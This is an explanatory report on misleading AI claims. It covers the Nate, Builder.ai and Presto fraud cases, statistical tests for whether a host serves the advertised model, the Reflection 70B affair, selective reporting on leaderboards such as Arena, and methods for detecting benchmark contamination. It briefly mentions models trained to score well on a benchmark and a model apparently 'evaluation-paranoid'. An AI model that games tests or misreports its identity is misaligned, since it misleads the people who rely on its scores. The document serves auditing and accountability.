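Nate did try to build the product. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release about a parallel criminal indictment, Saniger acquired AI technology from another firm and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology never completed purchases consistently. Prosecutors put the automation rate at "effectively zero percent". They allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate, calling the data a trade secret. If so, most of Nate's employees could have repeated the claim in good faith.

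Investors who tried the app would have had trouble discovering this. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' e-mail addresses, so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. A fast purchase from a known account would therefore have been little evidence that the app worked without hidden workers. An investigator needs to buy from an account the company can't recognize.

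Because Nate claimed to work across online shops generally, an investigator could also have opened a small one and recorded the network address, typing speed and corrections as its order form was filled in. Workers can hide their location and programs can imitate human typing, so no single visit would be conclusive. But if Nate had automated 93% of purchases, two test purchases chosen at random would both have needed a person less than 0.5% of the time (0.07²). An honest app with a disclosed human fallback would also complete an occasional purchase manually, but rarely two out of two.

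The Information, a technology news site, made the practice public in June 2022. Two people with direct knowledge told its reporter that workers had entered the data for "a significant portion" of transactions in 2021, so some orders went through hours after the customer pressed the button. This is a weaker claim than an automation rate of zero. Timing may explain the difference, because according to the SEC, Nate began using bots in the fall of 2021. These are simple programs that work only on websites they have been prepared for. The bots did some of the work from then on, but Saniger had pitched a different technology to investors. He had told them that Nate's neural networks "understand HTML", the code of web pages, and had criticized bots for crashing whenever a shop changed its site.

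According to *The First Real Test*, an alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly maintained even after the article that human workers completed purchases only in certain "edge cases". He failed to raise a third round of funding, and Nate closed in January 2023. In April 2025, the SEC filed a complaint against him, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. Saniger was living in Spain, and as of that July the SEC had not yet been able to serve him with its complaint, according to Leiva, Kernisky and Magee's *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing* (2025).

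MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI* (2025) reports his not-guilty plea in December 2025 and his release on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. Quinn Emanuel described both the civil and criminal cases as still in their early stages in mid-2026. The civil court had scheduled a first conference for June 26, and the criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5. The firm considers this the first case about AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement. The allegations are detailed and partly based on documents, but prosecutors still have to prove them.

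### Builder.ai

Weeks after the charges against Saniger, a similar story spread about Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom-made apps and was once worth $1.5 billion. As the company collapsed, Mashable, MSN and other outlets reported that its AI was really 700 engineers in India. The Pragmatic Engineer also repeated the story, but retracted it after interviewing former employees. The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting.

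Former engineers described a working code generator in the Natasha product family, which about 15 people built on top of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. It planned the code, wrote tests, generated the code and proposed it for inclusion only if the tests passed. Separately, outsourcing firms in several countries supplied 500 to 1,000 developers, who built apps for customers. The figure of 700 probably came from these developers. The company had not completely hidden them, since its 2021 publicity included a promise, written in Natasha's voice, to build apps with "my network of geeks".

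The former engineers have a stake in this account, because some fear the viral story will damage their careers. They are well placed to say what they built, but less so to say what salespeople promised or how much of a typical app the generator wrote.

An older accusation has better support. In 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal's *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy* (Purnell and Olson, 2019) reported that current and former employees said it exaggerated its AI to attract customers and investors. Robert Holdheim, its chief business officer, had sued and alleged that the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, told investors a product was 80% finished when work had barely begun, according to Industrial Automation India's *This AI startup claims to automate app making but actually just uses*. The company replied that it used language processing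 to estimate prices and schedules, and a "decision tree" to assign tasks to engineers. It also called its method "Human-assisted AI", according to The Next Web's *This startup's 'AI' to build your apps is just a bunch of* (2019). That label discloses that people are involved, but not how much of the work they do.

The 2025 evidence about Builder.ai is mostly about money. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reports that the company forecast 2024 sales of $220 million to lenders and later disclosed about $50 million. Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings* describes an alleged exchange of nearly matching invoices with an Indian firm, whose co-founder called the allegations baseless. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) reports that a US subpoena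 sought a former finance chief's communications with the auditor, in an investigation of possible wire fraud, securities fraud and conspiracy. Crosby's *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* (2026) describes an Indian criminal complaint against the founder over millions of dollars taken from a defunct electronics manufacturer. None of this is evidence that programmers typed answers while posing as a machine, because a company can inflate its revenue and still have a real product.

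### Presto Automation

Presto Automation, a California company, sold a system called Presto Voice that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's January 2025 order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, describes how the first version of the company's own system, which restaurants received from September 2022, relied on human workers. Speech recognition turned the driver's words into text, a human agent in a place such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software turned the confirmation into speech. Agents did this for every order, yet in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. A newer version, on trial from June 2023, still needed agents for about 70% of orders.

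The company also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, which counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If 100 drivers place orders and the staff step in for five, this rate is 95% even if remote workers entered all 100. The figure could help a restaurant manager decide how many people to put on a shift, but an investor would reasonably take it to mean that machines handled 95 of every 100 orders, as one stock analyst who followed Presto did. The reported rate was also not typical, since Presto disclosed in December 2023 that restaurants using its own technology averaged 85% and only some reached 95%.

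Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* compares Presto's August 2023 claim that its system handled over 95% of orders "without any human intervention" with a November filing that reported human help with 70% of orders. Presto clarified in December that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants trying the newer version. At most locations with Presto's own technology, people helped with every order.

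Several executives had seen the problem. In October 2022 one warned colleagues against quoting an automation rate to customers because it implied "no supervision which isn't true", and in January 2023 another objected that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". The SEC still brought its case under a provision that requires only negligence. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law and imposed no fine, after considering the company's finances and cooperation.

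Presto had also passed off another company's technology as its own. From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, but Presto called it "our technology" in its filings. Hi Auto also provided the success rates, which Presto had not verified. Most AI products rely on another company's model, but investors who believed that Presto owned the technology could not judge the risk of losing the supplier, and they would have credited Presto's engineers with Hi Auto's results.

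### Testing which model a service runs

Customers of language models face a similar uncertainty. They usually send prompts to an endpoint, the address of a model running on a company's computers, and get back text. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host can save money by running a smaller or more heavily compressed model under the advertised name.

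An investigator who has both models' weight files can compare them directly, starting with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file. If the hashes match, the files are for practical purposes identical, but a mismatch reveals little because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash. The investigator then subtracts one model's weights from the other's, matrix by matrix. The differences are usually small if one model was fine-tuned (trained further) from the other, and about as large as the weights themselves if the two were trained separately from scratch.

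A cheap and popular way of fine-tuning, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), makes the family relation still easier to see. It keeps the original matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows, and the rank of W′ − W can't exceed r, however large W is. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns and r = 16, fine-tuning adjusts 262,144 numbers in place of about 67 million. Subtracting the true parent leaves a matrix of low rank, apart from rounding, while subtracting the wrong parent does not. This can establish what a published file contains. It can't establish that a host is running that file.

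An investigator can use a two-sample test to check whether a service runs the model it claims to run. The investigator runs a trusted copy of the model from the published weights, then collects several answers per prompt from both the copy and the service, using the same prompts and settings. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, both draw their answers from the same distribution. A single differing answer does not prove substitution, because most services pick tokens partly at random.

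The test statistic measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. One choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is

D = S(service, service) + S(copy, copy) − 2 S(service, copy),

where each S is the average similarity between answers from the two sources in parentheses. If both sources run the same model, answers resemble each other about as much across the two sets as within them, and D is close to zero.

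Suppose the prompt asks for a color in one word. The service answers "blue" nine times and "red" once, while the trusted copy answers "blue" three times and "red" seven times. If identical answers have similarity 1 and different ones 0, and each answer is also compared with itself, then D = 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.72. To check whether chance could easily produce this value, the investigator pools the 20 answers and relabels ten of them as the service's. There are 184,756 ways to do this, and 3,652 of them give a D of at least 0.72. Their share, about 0.02, is the permutation p-value. With more answers there are too many relabelings to list, so the investigator draws B of them at random, counts the number b that give a D at least as large as the observed one, and reports (b + 1)/(B + 1).

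A p-value of 0.02 means that two identical models would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, not that the host is 98% likely to be cheating.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing*, using a measure of similarity that compares texts position by position. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median statistical power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, meaning it typically caught a change about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different outputs from the published weights. At a 5% threshold, 31 faithful endpoints would produce only one or two false alarms on average, so chance can't explain most of the 11. The other 20 may not all be faithful, since the test misses some changes. The survey is now out of date because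 hosts often change their software and have replaced those models.

Later work has focused on hosts that try to avoid detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that text-only tests are poor at detecting subtle compression and hosts that substitute another model for only some requests. Partial substitution is hard to detect because D is a squared distance. If a host swaps the model for a fraction ε of requests, the gap between the two distributions is multiplied by ε, and D by ε². Swapping 10% of requests therefore reduces D to 1% of its value under full substitution, and the investigator needs roughly 100 times as many samples. Token probabilities allow a sharper comparison, but many services don't provide them.

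In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot published a tool that checks outside hosts of its Kimi K2 model by comparing how they call software tools. Some hosts made far more badly formed calls than Moonshot's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" services, which resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 without the developer's authorization. Such services had supplied models for 187 academic papers, and about 46% of identity checks on three of the services failed. A reseller that names one closed model and delivers another has fewer innocent explanations than a host whose copy of Llama differs slightly from the original, though the reseller may itself have bought from a dishonest supplier.

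### Innocent mismatches

Compression is probably the most common innocent reason for a mismatch. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantization, makes the model cheaper to run but changes some of its answers. Customers can decide whether the lower price is worth it if the host discloses the quantization. Charging for the full model without disclosing it is harder to excuse, even though the model's name is arguably still correct.

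Configuration errors can have larger effects. Every chat model expects markers around the user's and the model's turns, and a host that formats them wrongly can make a good model look poor. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's own service. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Customers had complained of worse answers, and some suspected the company of deliberately degrading the model. An output test would have confirmed that something had changed, but not whether the cause was a bug or a deliberate choice.

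To narrow down the cause, an investigator can build several reference versions: the model at full precision, the model at 4 bits, the model with the wrong turn markers, and a smaller model from the same family. If the service's answers differ clearly from those of every version except the 4-bit one, compression is the best explanation.

A developer may also simply upload the wrong file. A hash recorded when the developer ran its tests makes this easy to check, because the correct file must reproduce it. (A different kind of mismatch, in which Meta submitted one version of Llama 4 to a leaderboard and released another, belongs to the next section.)

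### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said it was Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from a company called Glaive to notice and correct its own mistakes. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the published weights, they scored below the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Users who compared the weights found them closer to the older Llama 3 with a LoRA adjustment.

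Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and offered some testers a private endpoint. The endpoint performed better, but testers could not link it to any published file. Users then reported signs that it was passing their prompts to Claude. It sometimes identified itself as Anthropic's model, and it left out the word "Claude" when asked to repeat it. Users also limited its answers to a few tokens and checked where the text broke off. Model families divide words into tokens differently, and the breaks matched Claude's tokens better than Llama's.

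The self-identification is weak evidence, because a model trained on text that Claude wrote may well call itself Claude. The missing word suggests a filter, although odd training data might conceivably produce the same gap. The token breaks are the hardest to explain innocently, because fine-tuning a Llama model doesn't normally change how it divides words.

Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, published an explanation in October, along with weights, training data and test code. He admitted that the team had launched without properly checking the model. He had also found a bug in the test code that raised two mathematics scores, including one of 79.7% that should have been about 70%. He denied ever serving another company's model and said he was still trying to understand the missing word and the token breaks.

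A wrong upload could account for the poor performance of the first published weights, and the bug accounts for part of the announced scores, but neither explains the private endpoint's behavior. Outsiders could use the working weights released in October to test what Glaive had by then, but not to determine what had answered their prompts in September. Server logs and billing records from September could show whether the endpoint had sent requests to Anthropic.

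## Selective reporting and leaderboard scores

A company can sell exactly the model it tested and still publish a misleading score. Suppose Tallow's maker builds twelve versions that each read 94% of invoices correctly, and tests each on a separate batch of 100. Some batches will be easier than others, and on average the best of the twelve scores will be about 97.5%. Without altering any results, the company can advertise that score, not disclose the other eleven, and overstate Tallow's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points.

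Selective reporting means running several trials, model versions or tests and publishing only the favorable results. Retaking a launch video until the product works is an example. People can do this without meaning to deceive, since an engineer who picks the top-scoring version from a spreadsheet may believe its score is accurate.

### From votes to scores

The best-documented dispute about selective reporting concerns Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by public vote. It started as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The votes measure preference, so a well-written wrong answer can win.

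If Arena simply published win rates, a model that had met weak opponents would look strong. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the leaderboard, describe the method it uses to avoid this. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a score R and predicts that model i beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' scores. Equal scores give a predicted win rate of 50%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a 70-point lead. If B does equally well against C, the formula predicts that A would beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% win rate, even though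 no votes compared A and C directly.

Such predictions assume that a model's strength doesn't depend on what people ask. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. Withdrawing one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks was changing, altered the final ranking.

Every score also contains chance error. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error (the typical size of that error) is about 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

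### The best of N estimates

Let X₁ to X_N be the measured scores of N equally good versions, and let E stand for the average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. The highest score is never below X₁ and is sometimes above it. Therefore

E[max(X₁, …, X_N)] > E[X₁]

whenever chance plays any part in the scores.

Suppose a company submits 27 identical versions of a model and each collects 1,000 votes. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve averages 2.0 standard errors above the center, so the top-scoring version will score about 22 points too high on average. Two versions would give an excess of 6 points, ten versions 17, and fifty versions 25. A model with a 22-point lead is expected to win 53% of its votes. Few users would notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded table.

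Votes cast after release shrink the excess, because nobody chose the model based on those votes. If 1,000 new votes join the original 1,000, the expected excess falls from 22 points to 11, and with 3,000 new votes it falls to 5.5. Discarding the earlier votes removes the excess immediately, though ordinary chance error remains.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues assembled records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena's released data left out private tests of unreleased models. To find these tests, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, 27 codenamed models appeared to be Meta's and ten Google's. Another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images also appeared to be Meta's.

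Asking a model who made it is an unreliable method, as the Reflection 70B affair showed. Seven of the 27 attributions are based on four answers or fewer, and the other twenty on at least eight each. In its published reply, Arena disputes much of the paper but not the count of 27, which is probably about right.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the live site, submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

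Arena, which gives the lower score as 1054, replied correctly that the first pair's confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Intervals of roughly 20 points either way imply a standard error of about 11 for each score, and two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more about 28% of the time. But a company that can choose which result to publish can still benefit from noise. If it tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, that score will be 6 points too high on average.

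The paper's simulated gains are much larger and much less reliable. The simulation draws scores from a bell curve centered on 1200 and records the highest, so the gain depends almost entirely on the curve's width, which Arena objected was chosen arbitrarily. The latest version of the paper still contains inconsistent estimates, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in the main text and 50 points from twenty in an appendix. The first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, is a response to a third estimate, a gain of 100 points from twenty versions, which it disputes.

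When the versions are identical, the two sides nearly agree. For 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate an excess of about 18 points. Their approximation, σ√(2 ln N), overestimates the excess for this many versions, and the exact expected value is about 14. Arena's own simulation, which started from real voting data, produced about 11.

### Luck and real differences

Most of the remaining disagreement is about versions that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the paper's simulation mixes lucky scores with real quality differences, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

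A calculation can separate the real part of the winning version's lead from the part due to chance. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the chance error is again 11 points. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23, and the winner is expected to measure about 46 points above the family's average. The real share of that lead is 20²/(20² + 11²), or 77%. The chosen version is therefore about 35 points better than average, and its measured score is about 11 points too high. Fresh votes would remove that excess and leave the real lead.

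Arena is right that the 100-point figure can't be read as bias, because customers get a better model when a company finds and releases its best version. The critics are still right that the published score starts too high, that readers don't know how many versions competed, and that a provider with one submission competes against the best of 27.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% for the first copy to 49.9% for the last. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without getting better at everything else. Arena fairly objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human voters, so the size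 of the gain doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard.

Each side had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its main product. Each side also has some evidence for its position on whether private testing was secret. Arena had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

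### Arena's present rules

In its reply, Arena proposed that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, a model's score would be marked provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Arena adopted a broader but vaguer rule, which its *Leaderboard Changelog* dates to September 18, 2025. Any model that was tested anonymously and then released carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes.

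The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants before release, as capacity allows. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. Arena sends the results of anonymous tests privately to the provider. The provider may withdraw an unreleased model partway through testing, but nobody can stop a public model's test once it begins. If a model gets a score through early access on the site, the provider must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

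The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let providers of public models choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The newer version omits the sentence allowing this. Singh and colleagues most wanted Arena to publish every tested variant's score and to cap the number of variants tested at once, perhaps at three, but neither version adopts these changes. An outsider can now see that a score is preliminary, but not how many other variants the model beat. People can also try to manipulate the votes, and since September 2025 Arena has filtered out voters with statistically anomalous patterns.

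### Llama 4

On April 5, 2025, Meta released the first Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had ranked second on Arena. The ranked model was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta described as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality". Meta released the weights of a different version for public download. Users soon complained that the public version was worse than models ranked below Maverick.

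Meta gave two explanations. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, said the uneven quality came from services whose software still needed adjusting, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. A spokesperson said the company experiments with many custom variants and that the Arena model was one of them. The first explanation is plausible for some complaints, but it can't explain the Arena rank, which came from a different model.

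Within days, Arena announced the release of more than 2,000 battle results and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to optimize for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then tested the public version, which entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

Picking the best of 27 variants might add 22 points through luck, which is too little to explain a fall of thirty places. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, a 38-point gap contained nine models, so thirty places probably correspond to far more than 22 points. The main problem was that Meta reported one model's rank under another model's name. Meta may also have picked a lucky variant, but that would have added little.

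In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Combining scores this way can mislead readers even if every number is accurate. Suppose one version scores 90 for conversation and 60 for mathematics, and another scores 70 and 85. A table that lists 90 and 85 for a single model reports a combination that neither version achieved.

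LeCun's statement is fairly strong evidence that staff chose the models with the scores in mind, because he was a senior insider contradicting his employer's earlier publicity. But he was leaving after disagreements over research, and he said he had hardly been involved with the company's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

The experimental model ranked second, and Meta disclosed that it was experimental, but readers who took the rank to describe the Maverick they could download were misled. Staff must have known that the two models differed, since the tested version had its own name. This doesn't show that they intended to deceive, because they may have thought the label was enough disclosure.

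### The Grok 3 charts

A chart can also favor one model by showing a score based on more attempts. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 with a chart of results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Grok 3's highest score used a method called cons@64, in which the model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts. The chart showed no cons@64 score for the rival beside it, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and OpenAI employees protested. On a single attempt, both Grok 3 models in the chart scored below o3-mini-high.

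Choosing the most common of 64 answers can raise a score substantially without changing the model. Suppose a model takes a 30-question test. It always solves 15 questions, never solves 5, and solves each of the other 10 on 40% of attempts, with its wrong answers scattered over many values. On one attempt, it is expected to get 15 + 4 = 19 right, or 63%. With 64 attempts, the correct answer almost always gets the most votes on those ten questions, and the score rises to 25 out of 30, or 83%. Voting can also lower the score if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, because 64 attempts make that mistake nearly certain.

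Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's models with one another. That may show hypocrisy, but it doesn't make xAI's comparison equal. A cons@64 score is acceptable if the chart labels it, compares it with other cons@64 scores, and the customer can buy the same method at a known price. Tallow's maker had the same problem on a smaller scale when it tested the product by reading each invoice three times but sold a version that reads each invoice once.

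### How many hidden runs a lead can bear

Outsiders seldom know how many versions a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden versions it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. They divide the lead by its standard error. At the usual 5% threshold, the result must exceed about 1.64 for a single honest comparison, or about 2.9 if the company secretly picked the best of 27 versions whose leads vary independently.

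Versions of one model tend to fail the same questions on a fixed test, so testing more of them adds less chance of a lucky high score than testing independent models would. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions require as large an allowance for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones. The equivalent number depends on how strongly the versions' results correlate on the score the leaderboard uses. In one family of five related models, the correlation was 0.90 across all the questions pooled together, but 0.46 for the two-test average that determined the ranking. The smaller test had under a tenth of the questions but accounted for most of the chance variation in that average. On Arena, by contrast, each version answers different prompts for different voters, so chance errors are closer to independent.

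They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a separate ranking based on fixed tests. The top model led by 2.6 standard errors. That lead could hold up even if the provider had tried as many as 13 to 17 hidden versions, depending on how similar the versions were assumed to be. A stricter calculation lowered the limit to eight for one of the assumed levels of similarity. Nobody has shown that the provider tried that many.

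Of the 394 gaps on that leaderboard between neighboring models from different providers, 391 lacked statistical support, even assuming that no provider had hidden weaker versions. A company that advertises such a lead is usually advertising noise, and an investigator can say so without accusing it of hiding anything.

### Checking a reported score

An investigator can start by checking whether the full identifier beside the score, including any date or word such as "experimental", matches that of the product on sale. In the Llama 4 case this took a few minutes and found the main problem. A match isn't conclusive, because a provider can change a model without renaming it.

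Rerunning the released model is slower but can catch that too. On Arena, an investigator would compare the pre-release score with one computed only from new votes, and should expect some decline. If 27 identical versions had 1,000 votes each and the winner then collected 3,000 new ones, its score would typically drop by 22 points, and could easily drop by 40 through chance alone. A drop of 60 would need another explanation, such as a different model, a different configuration or a change in what visitors ask.

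The investigator should also compare all the models in a chart using the same number of attempts, voting rule and tools. If a rival model has only single-attempt scores, the fair comparison uses single-attempt scores for both models.

A count of the unpublished runs is the hardest thing to get, though companies and leaderboards can each supply one from their logs. Yang and Chen warn that a count alone is not enough, because their method assumes that the company fixed its list of candidates before it saw any results. If engineers look at the scores, adjust the model and submit it again, the calculation is no longer valid. A useful log therefore records when each version was built and which results its developers had seen by then. It should also include abandoned runs and the reason for abandoning each one, so that reviewers can distinguish legitimate repeats, such as those after a server crash,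 from repeats prompted by a low score.

Companies can avoid most of this trouble by using separate data to choose a version and to measure its performance. Tallow's maker can pick the best of its twelve versions on one set of invoices, run only that version on 1,000 new ones, and advertise the second result. In the example above, that result would be close to 94%, whichever version had won.

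## Detecting test questions in training data

Tallow's maker can measure its chosen version on 1,000 new invoices and still publish an inflated score, because the model may have been trained on those invoices without the engineers knowing. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. An investigator first has to find out whether the training data contained the test questions. The next section covers how many points this adds to a score.

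### How test questions get into training data

Test questions most commonly enter training data through web scraping. Researchers publish a benchmark, users copy it into code repositories and discuss the questions on forums, and a developer's crawler collects these pages. Developers often try to filter known tests out of their data. But Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that filters have bugs and may cover only some benchmarks. They call contamination "benign" when test sets slip through by accident, and they believe most existing cases are benign.

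Training data can contain inexact copies of test questions, because people reword them, translate them and paste them into study guides. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), which classifies the ways test information reaches a model, treats all of these as leaks of the question itself, because keeping the test private would have prevented them. Privacy doesn't prevent leaks through the source material. If researchers write a private medical test from published case reports, a model trained on those reports may reproduce the answers even though nobody leaked a question.

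Companies also buy data. Suppose Tallow's maker pays a vendor for 50,000 labeled invoices, and the vendor has padded the order with a public test set. Tallow's maker may not know this, even if the vendor does.

Deliberately including benchmark questions in training data can also be legitimate. Many benchmarks have a training split for training models and a test split for scoring them. The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, disclosed that they used the training split of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The claim that OLMo 2 "trained on GSM8K" is therefore true, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Training on the test split and then advertising the score would not be legitimate.

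Finding the test split in a company's training data shows that the model was exposed to it, but not who put it there or why. A single copy among billions of web pages could easily be an accident. A cleaned and reformatted copy that appears forty times in a small fine-tuning set is less likely to have come from a crawler, though a vendor might have supplied it.

### Searching the corpus

An investigator with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. A program cuts each question into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and looks for them in the training documents. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on compact language models for robots, describes a search of this kind. Its developers indexed the five-word sequences in benchmark questions, retrieved training documents that shared them, and compared both the questions and the answers. They gave rare sequences more weight.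 In an invoice test, for example, a match on "nine crates of Danish turbines" should count for much more than a match on "please pay the total amount", which would appear in thousands of harmless documents.

False alarms typically occur when a test and the training data share a source. SQuAD is a reading test built on Wikipedia passages, so a search will find those passages in the data of any model trained on Wikipedia, even if the data doesn't include the test questions. Searches usually miss copies that have been reworded or translated. To catch rewording, *IronLLM*'s developers also searched their fine-tuning data using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They counted a match only if the training example asked for the same thing as the test question.

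Outsiders rarely have access to the training data. When a developer reports searching it for test questions, they have to trust the developer's choice of benchmarks and its definition of a match.

### Marker strings

In 2022 the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, put a unique string of random-looking characters, called a canary string, in their files and asked developers to discard any document containing it. Outsiders with only black-box access to a model can also test it by asking it to produce the string with web search turned off. Guessing the string is practically impossible, so a model that succeeds has trained on some document that contains it.

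The LessWrong forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, three Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro among the models that had learned the canary string. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concluded from Gemini's ability to reproduce the string that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

A model that can reproduce the canary string has not necessarily trained on the test questions. The string also appears in blog posts about AI testing, and the makers of other benchmarks have built it into their own markers. Dave Orr confirmed that Google doesn't filter by canary string and removes benchmark material by other methods. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini explained that Google looks for the text of the questions. A page that quotes the string but no questions would pass such a filter, and the model could learn the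 string from it. Checking for the string can just as easily miss questions that were copied without it.

### Unusually probable words

With access to token probabilities, an investigator can check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a test question. Averaging over all the tokens works badly because most are easy to predict even in text the model hasn't seen. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the K% least probable tokens, with K usually set to 20. For a ten-token sentence, it uses the two least probable tokens. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is about −3.5. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4, which gives the investigator some reason to suspect that the sentence was in the training data.

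Researchers evaluate such scores by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 in its original tests.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that much of this success did not come from detecting training data. One prominent test of Min-K% had used Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as the seen texts and later articles as the unseen ones. Articles from different years differ in topic and style, so a score could separate the two groups without detecting whether the model had trained on them. Maini and colleagues replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text from the same period as the model's training data, but which the model had never trained on. Min-K% still distinguished the older text from the newer,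 with an AUC of 0.7. When seen and unseen Wikipedia text came from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

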